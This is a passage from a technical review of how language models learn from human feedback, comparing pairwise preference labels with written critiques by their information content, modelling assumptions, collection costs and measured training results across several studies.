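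In Curci and colleagues' experiments, data from a single pair of models did consistently worse than data from many models ranked by a judge. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing the responses from more models, still without a judge, closed part of the gap for most of the models they trained. Geng and colleagues had found almost no gap for the 7-billion-parameter version, where single-pair data raised the score from 50.0 to 55.0 and judged data raised it to 54.8. The two studies used different model sizes, generators and benchmarks, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

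## What can each kind of feedback express?

A comparison records which response won but not why, so a model trained on comparisons can learn to treat bullet points as a sign of quality. A critique can give the reason, but it also leaves out information. Some of these limits come from the feedback itself, while others come from the choice of responses to compare or from the loss function.

### Counting the information

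A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking the best of four responses carries at most 2 bits. Ranking all four allows $4! = 24$ orders and carries at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.58$ bits. Tang and Feng recount that OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT and split each one into every possible pair. A ranking of four then becomes six pairs, which together carry at most 4.58 bits rather than 6, because the order of some pairs follows from the others. Developers don't always use the whole ranking. If they keep only the best and worst responses, the loss receives a single comparison.

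Labels reach these limits only if annotators never err and every outcome was equally likely beforehand. Suppose each pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 70% of the time,

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.7, \qquad e \approx 0.18$$

A label from either annotator then carries

$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \approx 0.31 \text{ bit}$$

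Identifying the correct one of 1,000 equally likely accounts of what people want takes about 10 bits, which means at least 10 perfect comparisons or 32 noisy ones that carry about 0.31 bit each. A second annotator's label on the same pair adds less than the first, since the two labels together carry about 0.50 bit. This calculation applies only when disagreement comes from mistakes. If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, their disagreement is information about the people the model will serve.

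The comparable figure for a critique depends on how much it reduces the learner's uncertainty, not on its word count. Encoding the sentence "The closing date is wrong; the notice gives 3 March" takes many bits, but a lot of them record phrasing that could change without altering the point. If eight kinds of fault are equally common, naming the right one carries 3 bits, however many words the annotator uses. Naming the correct day in March would add almost 5 bits for a learner without the notice, but very little for one that has the notice and now knows to check the date. A long critique may also be wrong, or repeat what the learner already knew.

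### What a comparison leaves out

When an annotator prefers summary B to summary A, the label doesn't show why the annotator preferred B, where the fault lies, or whether a third summary would be better than both. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. A standard preference model lacks the background knowledge behind that assumption and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

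How much information a ranking label leaves out depends on the pair. If the annotator compares summary A with a revision that differs only in the date, a reader can infer from the label both the reason for the choice and the part of the text it concerns. A large set of ordinary pairs can also separate the possible reasons, provided that qualities such as length and accuracy vary independently. For example, if the preferred summary always has the right date but is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the other, length can't explain the choices.

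Comparisons can even show that a response nobody has seen would be better than the ones compared. Suppose a summary's score is the sum of $d$ for a correct date and $o$ for mentioning the reopening. If a consistent annotator prefers B to A, then $d > o$. If the same annotator prefers A to summary D, which has the wrong date and omits the reopening, then $o > 0$. The fully correct summary C scores $d + o$, so it beats all three. This inference works only if the qualities add up and the learner represents them separately. Comparisons also can't reveal a quality that every response lacks. If no summary mentions where readers can return books, comparing the summaries won't show that readers want to know, but an annotator can write "Add where to return books."

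Comparisons don't establish absolute quality either, because they only determine scores relative to one another. A choice between two good summaries looks the same as a choice between two bad ones. A developer could address this by including a response of known quality in some comparisons.

### What the data determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records and ask what they contain before anyone assumes a hidden score. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of times that response $a$ beat response $b$ on a given prompt. The preference information in the data is the win rate

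$$w_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_{ab} + n_{ba}}$$

for each pair that annotators compared. For any other pair it is undefined, so a prediction there rests on the learner's assumptions.

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the win rates only if the odds multiply. If annotators prefer B to A by 3 to 1 and C to B by 2 to 1, they must prefer C to A by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they actually prefer C to A by 3 to 1, no scores fit all three win rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that suitable scores always exist when the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are independent samples, for instance from a good generator and a bad one. They warn that the model may be wrong when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, although dependent samples can still have win rates that obey the rule. This creates a tension for dataset designers, because edited pairs also best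 reveal the reason for a preference.

When no set of scores can reproduce the real win rates, training approaches the scores whose predicted win rates have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. More data doesn't remove the remaining error. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 points when it didn't.

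Even with a correct model, the choice of pairs affects how well it learns. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors: margin, the gap between scores, and connectivity, how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on general instructions from UltraFeedback. The model trained on the SHP dataset had smaller margins than the one trained on HH-RLHF (8.8 against 10.8) but more than four times the connectivity, and it ranked more test pairs correctly (78.4% against 74.0%). Training on UltraFeedback's own comparisons gave large margins, fairly high connectivity and 82.2% accuracy. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

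### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three readers rank a brief summary X, a detailed summary Y and a friendly summary Z from best to worst. The first reader's order is X, Y, Z, the second's is Y, Z, X, and the third's is Z, X, Y. Each reader is consistent, yet two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Comparisons can record this cycle, but Bradley–Terry scores can't represent it. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict an even split for every pair. If 80% of the comparisons are between X and Y, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks X first, Z second and Y last. This ranking results from how often each pair appeared, and it contradicts two of the three majority preferences, Z over X and Y over Z.

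General preference models avoid the problem by scoring the pair instead of each response. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, the score satisfies $s(y, y') = -s(y', y)$, and nothing forces it to be a difference between two individual scores. A simple version represents each response as an arrow in a plane, with coordinates $(v_1, v_2)$, and sets

$$s(y, y') = v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1$$

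Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, then form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same amount. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it on cyclic preference datasets constructed from UltraFeedback, and concluded that the pairwise scores captured the cycles better. Because the datasets were constructed to be cyclic, the result shows what such a model can represent, not how often annotators' preferences are cyclic. A model can also treat preferences as partly consistent and partly cyclic, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) does by separating them into a ranking and a small number of cycles.

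With cyclic preferences, there may be no best response to train towards. One alternative is to train towards a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any competitor, such as writing X, Y and Z a third of the time each. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied Direct Nash Optimization, which aims for such a mixture. In the practical version, however, a model rates each response on a single scale, the developer keeps pairs with a large difference in rating, and training uses the DPO loss. Ratings on a single scale can't form a cycle, so any cycle is lost before training. The method raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, but this is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

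### What a critique leaves out

A comment such as "The closing date is wrong" identifies a fault but not how serious it is. If the annotator also revises the text, the revision shows which version is better, but not by how much. A single comparison has the same limitation, though many comparisons can show the size of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a revision that 60% of annotators prefer scores 0.4 points higher than the original, and one that 95% prefer scores 2.9 points higher. Annotators can also describe how bad a fault is, for example as "serious" or "a quibble", but they may use these words differently, so a developer would need comparisons or ratings to calibrate them.

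Critiques can also leave a trade-off unresolved. An annotator may correctly write that summary A has the wrong date and summary B omits the reopening, without saying which summary to use. The annotator can resolve this by choosing B or by writing a rule, such as "A wrong date is worse than an omission." Rules like this work well for a few distinct qualities, but it is much harder to write down how many extra words a reader would accept for each extra detail. Repeated choices between shorter and longer summaries would give an estimate.

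Some preferences are hard to put into words. A reader may reliably prefer one opening paragraph to another without being able to explain why. If the reader has to give a reason on an annotation form, they may offer a plausible one that had no influence on the choice. Part of the difficulty is finding the words, because a person who can't explain a preference may still recognise the explanation when a model generates it.

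### Words and choices as evidence about one reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a common mathematical treatment of words, corrections and comparisons. They wrote about robots, but their model also works for text if responses take the place of the robot's movements. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things that the person could have done. A grounding function $\psi$ links each option to the response or responses it stands for, and the person usually picks an option with a high reward:

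$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c)}[r(y)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c')}[r(y)]\big)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. For someone who never errs, library feedback would have these implications:

| Feedback | Options the annotator had | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
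| Comparison | Summaries A and B | B has at least as high a reward as A |
| Revision treated as an improvement | The revision and A | The revision has at least as high a reward as A |
| Revision treated as a correction | Every edit the annotator could have made to A | This edit gives at least as high a reward as any other |
| Words | Every comment the annotator could have written | Summaries that fit this comment have at least as high an average reward as those that fit any other |

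The same revision can therefore support a weak or a strong conclusion, depending on which alternatives the learner assumes. Jeon and colleagues note that guessing at unlisted options is risky. If an annotator fixed the date because it was the quickest edit, a learner that assumes they considered every other edit will infer too much.

Considering what a person could have said instead also helps with interpreting their words. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, deleting a wrong date from a summary removes the error, but an annotator who wanted the date deleted would probably have written "Leave out the date."

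A comment can show which of two reasons led a reader to choose a summary, even when the choice itself does not. Suppose a reader values either only correct dates or only brevity, with equal probability, and gives 2 points to a summary that has the valued quality. Summary B has correct dates and is short, while summary A has neither quality. With $\beta = 1$, either kind of reader would choose B over A 88% of the time, so the choice leaves the two explanations equally likely.

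Suppose the reader now chooses between two comments, "Fix the date", which fits summaries B and C, and "Make it shorter", which fits B and D. For a reader who values dates, B and C average 2 points and B and D average 1, so this reader writes "Fix the date" 73% of the time. A reader who values brevity writes it 27% of the time. Seeing "Fix the date" therefore raises the probability that the reader values dates from 50% to 73%, or to 95% if the reader is more reliable, at $\beta = 3$.

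This treatment depends on knowing which responses fit a comment, and Jeon and colleagues call this a key difficulty. It also assumes that a single reward function explains all the feedback, so it excludes cyclic preferences.

### When language feedback is exponentially faster

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that tries an action, receives a comment and never sees the reward. The learner considers hypotheses, each of which is a text that fully describes the task, and rejects those that the comments contradict. The proof needs three assumptions:

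1. The learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
2. The learner has a way to check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis.
3. Comments may be noisy but are unbiased, so on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult it is to learn from text feedback. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at every step, two hypotheses can closely fit the earlier feedback but disagree about the next action's reward. Random text rules out no hypotheses, so its dimension is infinite. If the comments let the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that differ in reward, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from rewards.

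The exponential advantage appears in a problem with $L$ reasoning steps and $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible choices at each step, where only one complete sequence is correct. The last column below ignores constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Growth in difficulty | With 10 choices and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
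| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

When feedback is a single verdict on the whole sequence, the learner has to search through complete sequences. If the feedback gives the position of the first mistake, the learner can solve one step at a time, and if it gives a correction, the learner no longer has to search within each step.

The exponential search comes from the all-or-nothing reward, and comparisons can avoid it if the annotator recognises partial progress. Suppose an annotator always prefers the attempt with more correct steps. The learner can compare two attempts that differ at only one step, keep the better one and try the next choice. Nine comparisons are enough to find the right choice among ten, so 45 are enough for all five steps. Corrections are still about nine times faster in this example.

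The theory concerns a learner that chooses its next action, rather than one that trains on a fixed dataset. Xu, Nie and colleagues tested an approximate version by prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the games Battleship and Minesweeper, without changing the model's weights. This version scored higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting. They acknowledge that a language model may not generate good hypotheses or judge them fairly, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

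### Putting comparison data into words

If annotators choose for reasons that can be put into words, a language model given those reasons in writing should be able to reproduce their choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a procedure for finding such reasons. A language model reads comparisons and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The procedure then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them and removes those that perform poorly. The measure of success is agreement, the share of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it judges the pairs using the final list.

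In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) adapted the method to write an instruction of 150 to 300 words from only 20 comparisons. They tested how well the principles captured preferences by having a judge model count how many principles each response satisfied, then predicting that the response with the higher count was the preferred one. Averaged over five datasets, these predictions were correct 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the same judge without the principles.

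The effect of the principles varied widely across datasets. On a dataset of secure and vulnerable code, they raised accuracy from 45.0% to 66.7%. On the other four datasets, they lowered it by about 1 point on average, with small gains on code correctness and therapy responses and losses on technical questions and common misconceptions. The judge could make most of its correct judgments without the principles. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a written list contains the preferences, because the judge already has preferences of its own.

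Krishnan and colleagues also gave the full instruction to Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and compared its responses with those of a copy trained with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. The judge preferred the instructed model on all seven datasets, though not conclusively on HH-Helpful, which covers requests of every kind. There, the instructed model beat the unmodified model only 55% of the time, while the DPO model beat it 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that such varied preferences don't reduce to a few principles. Using more comparisons, up to 50, did not reliably help. The result may have occurred because the researchers used one short text for every request and didn't try separate instructions for different tasks.

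The judge was also least dependable on HH-Helpful. Its verdicts on the three models formed a cycle for 13% to 25% of instructions, depending on the dataset. The rate on HH-Helpful was 25%, the same as three coin flips would produce. No humans checked these results.

Wojtowicz and colleagues translate choices into named dimensions instead of rules. For a sample of pairs, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method finds a direction for each dimension in the numerical representations of the options. These directions account for 15% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language-model responses. The percentages measure variation between the options, most of which people may ignore when choosing, so they don't show how much of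 people's preferences the dimensions explain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues asked about 450 people to make 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and about as many others to make 20 choices each between films. A model restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than one restricted to the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It also did at least as well as a model using the directions along which the options varied most. The named dimensions therefore captured something relevant to people's choices, but the study included no such experiment with language-model responses.

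Other participants saw the model's inferences written out after each choice and could accept or remove them. For dilemmas, this feedback raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. For films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant, although participants clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste. A description that people recognise as their own may therefore not help predict their choices. Letting people adjust the strength of each inference worked better for films, adding 2.6 points.

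## What does each kind of feedback cost to collect?

A critique can carry more information than a comparison, but this advantage matters less if the critique takes many times longer to produce. CH-Wang and colleagues made the best direct measurement of the difference. Their annotators read pairs of long responses to demanding questions about a document. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds per pair. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked in both responses and gave their reasons, each pair took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

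Annotators probably spend most of their time reading and deciding, whichever kind of feedback they give. In the longer task, they marked about ten passages per pair and selected nearly four reasons for each. They could not have done all that in an extra 36 seconds, so unless the two sets of timings differed in some other way, the marking must have replaced some of the deliberation that goes into a comparison alone.

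The reasons were also quick to give, because annotators could tick boxes instead of writing. In a pilot, three annotators had explained their marks in their own words, and the researchers condensed the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. A critique written from scratch may take longer. The 9% also applies only to annotators who have to read both responses anyway, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether annotators could mark one response just as well without reading the other.

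In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave the same crowd workers two tasks on shorter answers to factual questions. In one, a worker marked the errors and omissions in a single answer and then corrected it. In the other, a worker compared four answers to the same question, which make six pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65.

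| Study | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compare two long responses | 419 seconds |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compare them, mark passages and give reasons | 455 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four short answers in six pairs | About 6 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Mark the faults in one short answer and correct it | About 6 minutes |
| Earlier researchers, cited by Wu and colleagues | Write a short answer from scratch | About 15 minutes |

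A comparison took about one minute in Wu and colleagues' experiment and seven in CH-Wang and colleagues'. The answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment were shorter, and a worker could make six comparisons after reading four of them. After dropping ties, Wu and colleagues had about 5.3 usable pairs per question, at roughly 31 cents each. The price of a comparison therefore depends heavily on how many responses to the same prompt an annotator judges at once, although six pairs from four answers carry less information than six unrelated pairs.

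CH-Wang and colleagues make a similar calculation in favour of marked passages. Each disliked passage leads to a revision, which can be paired with the previous version for training. Including the original comparison, this gives an average of 10.4 pairs for 455 seconds of work, or 44 seconds per pair. They warn against judging by the number of pairs alone, since some kinds may be less useful for training than others.

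### How far annotators agree

If annotators often contradict one another, a developer may have to pay several of them to judge the same responses. CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators judge the same 100 items. Their agreement on which response was better had a Fleiss κ of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators choose each response equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.47 means that two annotators agree about 74% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues report similar agreement, 70%, on a selection of their summary comparisons.

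Agreement on exact passages was negligible, but annotators who hold the same opinions can still mark different passages. Suppose a long response has 20 faults that every annotator would acknowledge, and each annotator marks five of them at random. Two annotators will share an average of only 1.25 marks. They may also mark the same fault differently, with one selecting "13" and the other "on 13 March". Two people who choose different winners in a comparison have given different answers to the same question, but an annotator who leaves a passage unmarked may just not have bothered to mark it. To measure real disagreement, researchers would have to show annotators one another's marks and ask whether they accept them.

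Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring this by checking whether two workers found the same type of fault in the same part of an answer. On 300 examples, the workers rarely chose identical boundaries, but they agreed on 83% of sentence parts about whether there was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material, and on 92% of sentences about whether there was a factual error. They also agreed on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time, and 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of only 0.6. Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on specific faults than on comparisons, which they attribute to more concrete definitions.

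Having a second annotator compare the same pair of responses mainly makes the first comparison more reliable, while a second annotator's critique may identify a fault that the first annotator missed.

### Ratings as a substitute for comparisons

Inferring comparisons from ratings may be cheaper than collecting them directly, but the two methods often disagree. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten judgements. Rating the responses takes five, and a developer can infer the preferred response in each pair from the scores. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), thirteen crowd workers rated responses from a 7-billion-parameter model on a scale from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in 500 pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results for 59.4% of the pairs.

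| Result from ratings and direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in only one | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts thus involve a tie, and the two methods produced opposite winners for only about one pair in seven. However, a model trained with a contrastive loss learns nothing from ties. The winners differed in 34% of the pairs where both methods produced one.

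Some of this disagreement probably reflects ordinary differences between people, since different workers did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues checked individual workers' comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, while random verdicts in the same proportions would agree about 56%. The format may still matter, because the researchers combined three workers' verdicts for each format, which should have reduced individual differences. For one pair of responses, the workers who compared them preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down.

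The feedback format can also affect how a developer judges the trained system. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci003, a reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points, and one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who switches to ratings to save money could see either a clear loss or almost no difference, depending on the evaluation.

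### What the rest of the process costs

Annotators' time on the feedback is only part of the cost. Scheurer and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their summarisation data and human evaluations. They had 6,398 posts, including those set aside for development and testing, so the cost was at most about $6.25 per post. The total also covers the comparisons and ideal summaries that the same workers supplied, so it doesn't show how much the critiques cost.

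*HelpSteer3* describes a much larger effort, for which NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two vendors. Three to five annotators each wrote a 50-to-250-word critique of each response. They could look up facts online but not use language models. Scientific and programming tasks required relevant qualifications, such as a degree or software engineering experience. NVIDIA's researchers kept only the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most, because outliers in early data tended to be mistaken. They also skipped very long prompts and responses, which would have required more effort than the contracts covered.

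They then paid a separate group of annotators to revise the responses. Early on, these editors often ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary. Such edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, and the researchers note that deleting text is easier than writing it. Some tasks needed a second edit. Editors also wrote a summary of their changes, and a 70-billion-parameter model used it to check which critiques they had followed. The final data contained critiques of 81,642 responses but human revisions of only 14,461, partly because the researchers excluded responses that were already perfect or needed a complete rewrite.

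Using a model to revise responses saves the editors' wages, but the revisions still have to be checked. After supervised training on the human edits, NVIDIA's editing model left about 30% of responses unchanged even when the critiques described clear faults. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to copy, since most tokens in a human revision match the original and copying them gives a low loss. They solved the problem with a reward model and reinforcement learning, which added another dataset and two more stages of training. ILF instead selects from five revisions per critique by asking five questions about each, which takes 25 automatic checks.

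Comparisons don't need a refiner, but they need at least two responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues used four, and Bansal and colleagues used five. Generating more responses is usually cheap, but having people read them is not. The labels also become less useful as the model changes, because they concern mistakes the model may no longer make. A developer who wants comparisons of the current model's responses has to pay for new ones after each round of training. Most critiques become less useful for the same reason, though a general instruction such as "Copy the date from the notice" may still apply to later responses. A reward model can delay the expense by labelling new responses, but it becomes less reliable as those responses differ more from its training data.

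### Feedback from ordinary use

Users read a chatbot's responses anyway, so collecting their feedback avoids the biggest expense, which is paying people to read. Users also know what they wanted, while a hired annotator may have to guess. Kleine Buening and colleagues took roughly 50,000 user replies from *WildFeedback* (2024), and nobody had to pay users to write them. But that total doesn't show how many conversations someone had to search to find dissatisfied users, and training on a complaint still requires a refiner or a loss that can use it.

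Users can also make comparisons, as when ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses and asks the user to choose one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that some users may click at random and that the company can't easily check their choices. It can't insert questions with known answers into a user's own conversation or require the user to judge the same pair twice.

Their solution is to generate the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is usually better. If $\mu$ is the share of cases in which an attentive user would prefer A, and $\eta$ is a particular user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

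$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu = 0.98$. Over 50 comparisons, a user with $\eta = 0.98$ would choose A about 49 times, and one with $\eta = 0.2$ would choose it about 30 times. The company can therefore identify careless users without reading any responses. It needs an estimate of $\mu$, however, because a fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ would choose A as often as a careless one with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples. If the two models are equally good, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the method can't distinguish careful users from careless ones, so some users have to receive responses from a worse model. In its basic form, the method also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so it could mistake a careful user with unusual tastes for a careless one.

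Cai and Li simulated 400 users, each making 50 comparisons, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, which left 16,000 of the 20,000 labels. In their main tests, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 points higher when it was trained on this smaller set than on all the labels. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would answer or how carefully they would choose.

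Complaints are probably easier to collect in large numbers, since a user can complain in any message but can compare responses only when the service displays two. Comparisons are easier to use once collected, because the choice a user makes by clicking is already in the form that DPO requires.

### Feedback written by models

Language models can replace annotators for either kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents each. The price of a comparison covers asking the model twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If its answer changed, they recorded a tie. Human judgements in the same study cost about 17 cents each, averaged over ratings and comparisons.

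The saving depended on the choice of model. GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time, so the same comparisons would have cost about 26 cents each, more than the crowd workers charged. GPT-3.5 rated 47% of comparisons as ties, against 31% for people, which raised its cost per usable pair to about 2.4 cents. It agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did (62.7%). These prices and models are from 2023, so the same calculation would need new figures today.

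The fee for using a model depends on how much text it reads and writes, which changes the relative cost of critiques and comparisons. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens, each response has 400 and a critique has 100, and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. To compare two responses in both orders, the model reads 2,200 tokens and writes almost nothing. To critique one response, it reads 700 tokens and writes 100, which costs as much as reading 1,100, or half the price of the comparison. Having a refiner revise the response would cost as much as reading another 2,400 tokens, making revision the most expensive step.

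Many generated critiques are also of little use. The feedback model trained for *HelpSteer3* often described a response without suggesting how to improve it. NVIDIA's researchers estimated that only about two in ten critiques were useful, and they generated 64 to obtain 16. They sorted the critiques by counting words such as "however" and "lack", a simple method that they acknowledge wastes computation. At that rate, a useful critique costs four or five times as much as each critique generated, which would make it more expensive than the comparison in the example above.

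Models can provide feedback on a scale that few developers could afford with people. The Constitutional AI experiment used about 731,000 rounds of critique and revision. At the $1.65 that Wu and colleagues paid for each marked and corrected answer, the same number of answers from human annotators would have cost about $1.2 million. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that models could also mark passages, but that some human judgements should be kept, at least to check whether the trained model does what people want.

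## Which kind teaches more when the two are compared?

A developer who knows the price of a critique or a comparison also needs to know how much a model learns from it. Several experiments have tested text feedback against comparisons or scores, and text often does as well or better. When text does better, there are three possible explanations. The text may give the model more information per example. The model may be learning from responses written by a person or a stronger model, so that the gain comes more from good writing than from the feedback. Or the method designed for text may have a better loss function.

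A difference between a model trained on text feedback and one trained on rankings can come from the feedback, the model that applies it, or the training method. Suppose GPT-4 uses written critiques to correct library summaries, and one copy of a model trains on the corrections by SFT. Another copy trains with DPO on an annotator's choices between the model's own summaries. If the first copy makes fewer mistakes with dates, the critiques may be the reason. But GPT-4 might have fixed the dates without them, and SFT on the annotator's preferred summaries might have worked better than DPO did.

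### The same annotators, but different uses

For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, Scheurer and colleagues had the same person supply one comparison and one critique, so neither kind of feedback had more examples, easier posts or better annotators. But ILF fine-tuned GPT-3 on revisions, while the comparisons were used to train a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries generated by FeedME. They trained this reward model, a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, to answer whether a summary was excellent, with "yes" as the target for the preferred summary in each pair and "no" for the other.

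The picked summaries beat those of every fine-tuned model, whether the researchers used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. With 5,000, ILF's win rate against human-written summaries was 31.3%.

Much of the reward model's advantage could come from having 64 summaries of each post to choose from, while the ILF model wrote only one. A single FeedME summary beat the human one 22.5% of the time. If summaries were independent, at least one of four would beat the human summary 64% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost always would. The true figures are lower because summaries of the same post resemble one another, but even a mediocre reward model has plenty of good summaries to choose from.

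Scheurer and colleagues also had the reward model choose from 64 summaries by the ILF model. People preferred the chosen summaries to the human-written ones 50.8% of the time, about an even split given the standard error of 1.9 points. The researchers suggest that the system learned different things from critiques and comparisons. However, the figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. ILF had also produced a better summariser than FeedME, and any better summariser might have raised the result, however it was trained.

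The number of critiques did not reliably predict how much a model could learn from them. With 100 critiques, ILF did worse than FeedME, although 100 had been enough to beat FeedME in the 2022 experiment. Scheurer and colleagues think much of this difference may come from the critiques themselves, since the earlier ones were more prescriptive.

### What a thousand critiques can do

Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* that models learn more easily from critiques than from comparisons. They collected 1,000 prompts, each with a response, a human critique of its good and bad points, and a human revision. They fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct on this data, then had it critique and revise ChatGPT's responses to 80 questions. GPT-4 preferred the revised responses to the originals 56.6% of the time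 after one revision and 65.9% after five, counting each tie as half a win. In experiments with other models, the benefit of extra training examples levelled off at about 800.

With 80 questions, the standard error is about 5.6 points, so the gain from one revision could be chance, but the gain from five revisions probably isn't. Human judges gave a similar figure for one revision, 58.2%. The model did not improve ChatGPT's responses on mathematics, coding, estimation or writing.

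The study can't support the claim about comparisons, because none of its models learned from comparisons. The 1,000 human revisions were also carefully written demonstrations, and LIMA had already shown that a model can gain a lot from that many.

In another experiment in the study, Jin and colleagues did measure what critiques add. They trained one version of a model to write only the revised response, a second to write a first response and then a revision, and a third to write a first response, a critique and then a revision. They compared the versions on 486 prompts.

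| Version tested | Opponent | Win rate with human judges | Win rate with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, then revision | Revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Response, critique, then revision | Revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Response, critique, then revision | Response, then revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

With human judges, writing a draft first added 8.5 points above an even split, and adding the critique gained 4, which is less than two standard errors. Scheurer and colleagues got almost the same result when they tested their refiner, gaining 9.4 points from asking for a revision and another 4.5 from supplying a critique. A person wrote their critiques at test time, whereas Jin and colleagues' model wrote its own. The models that wrote longer sequences also used more computation per answer, so training on critiques wasn't their only advantage over the version that wrote only a revision.

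### How much the loss can change

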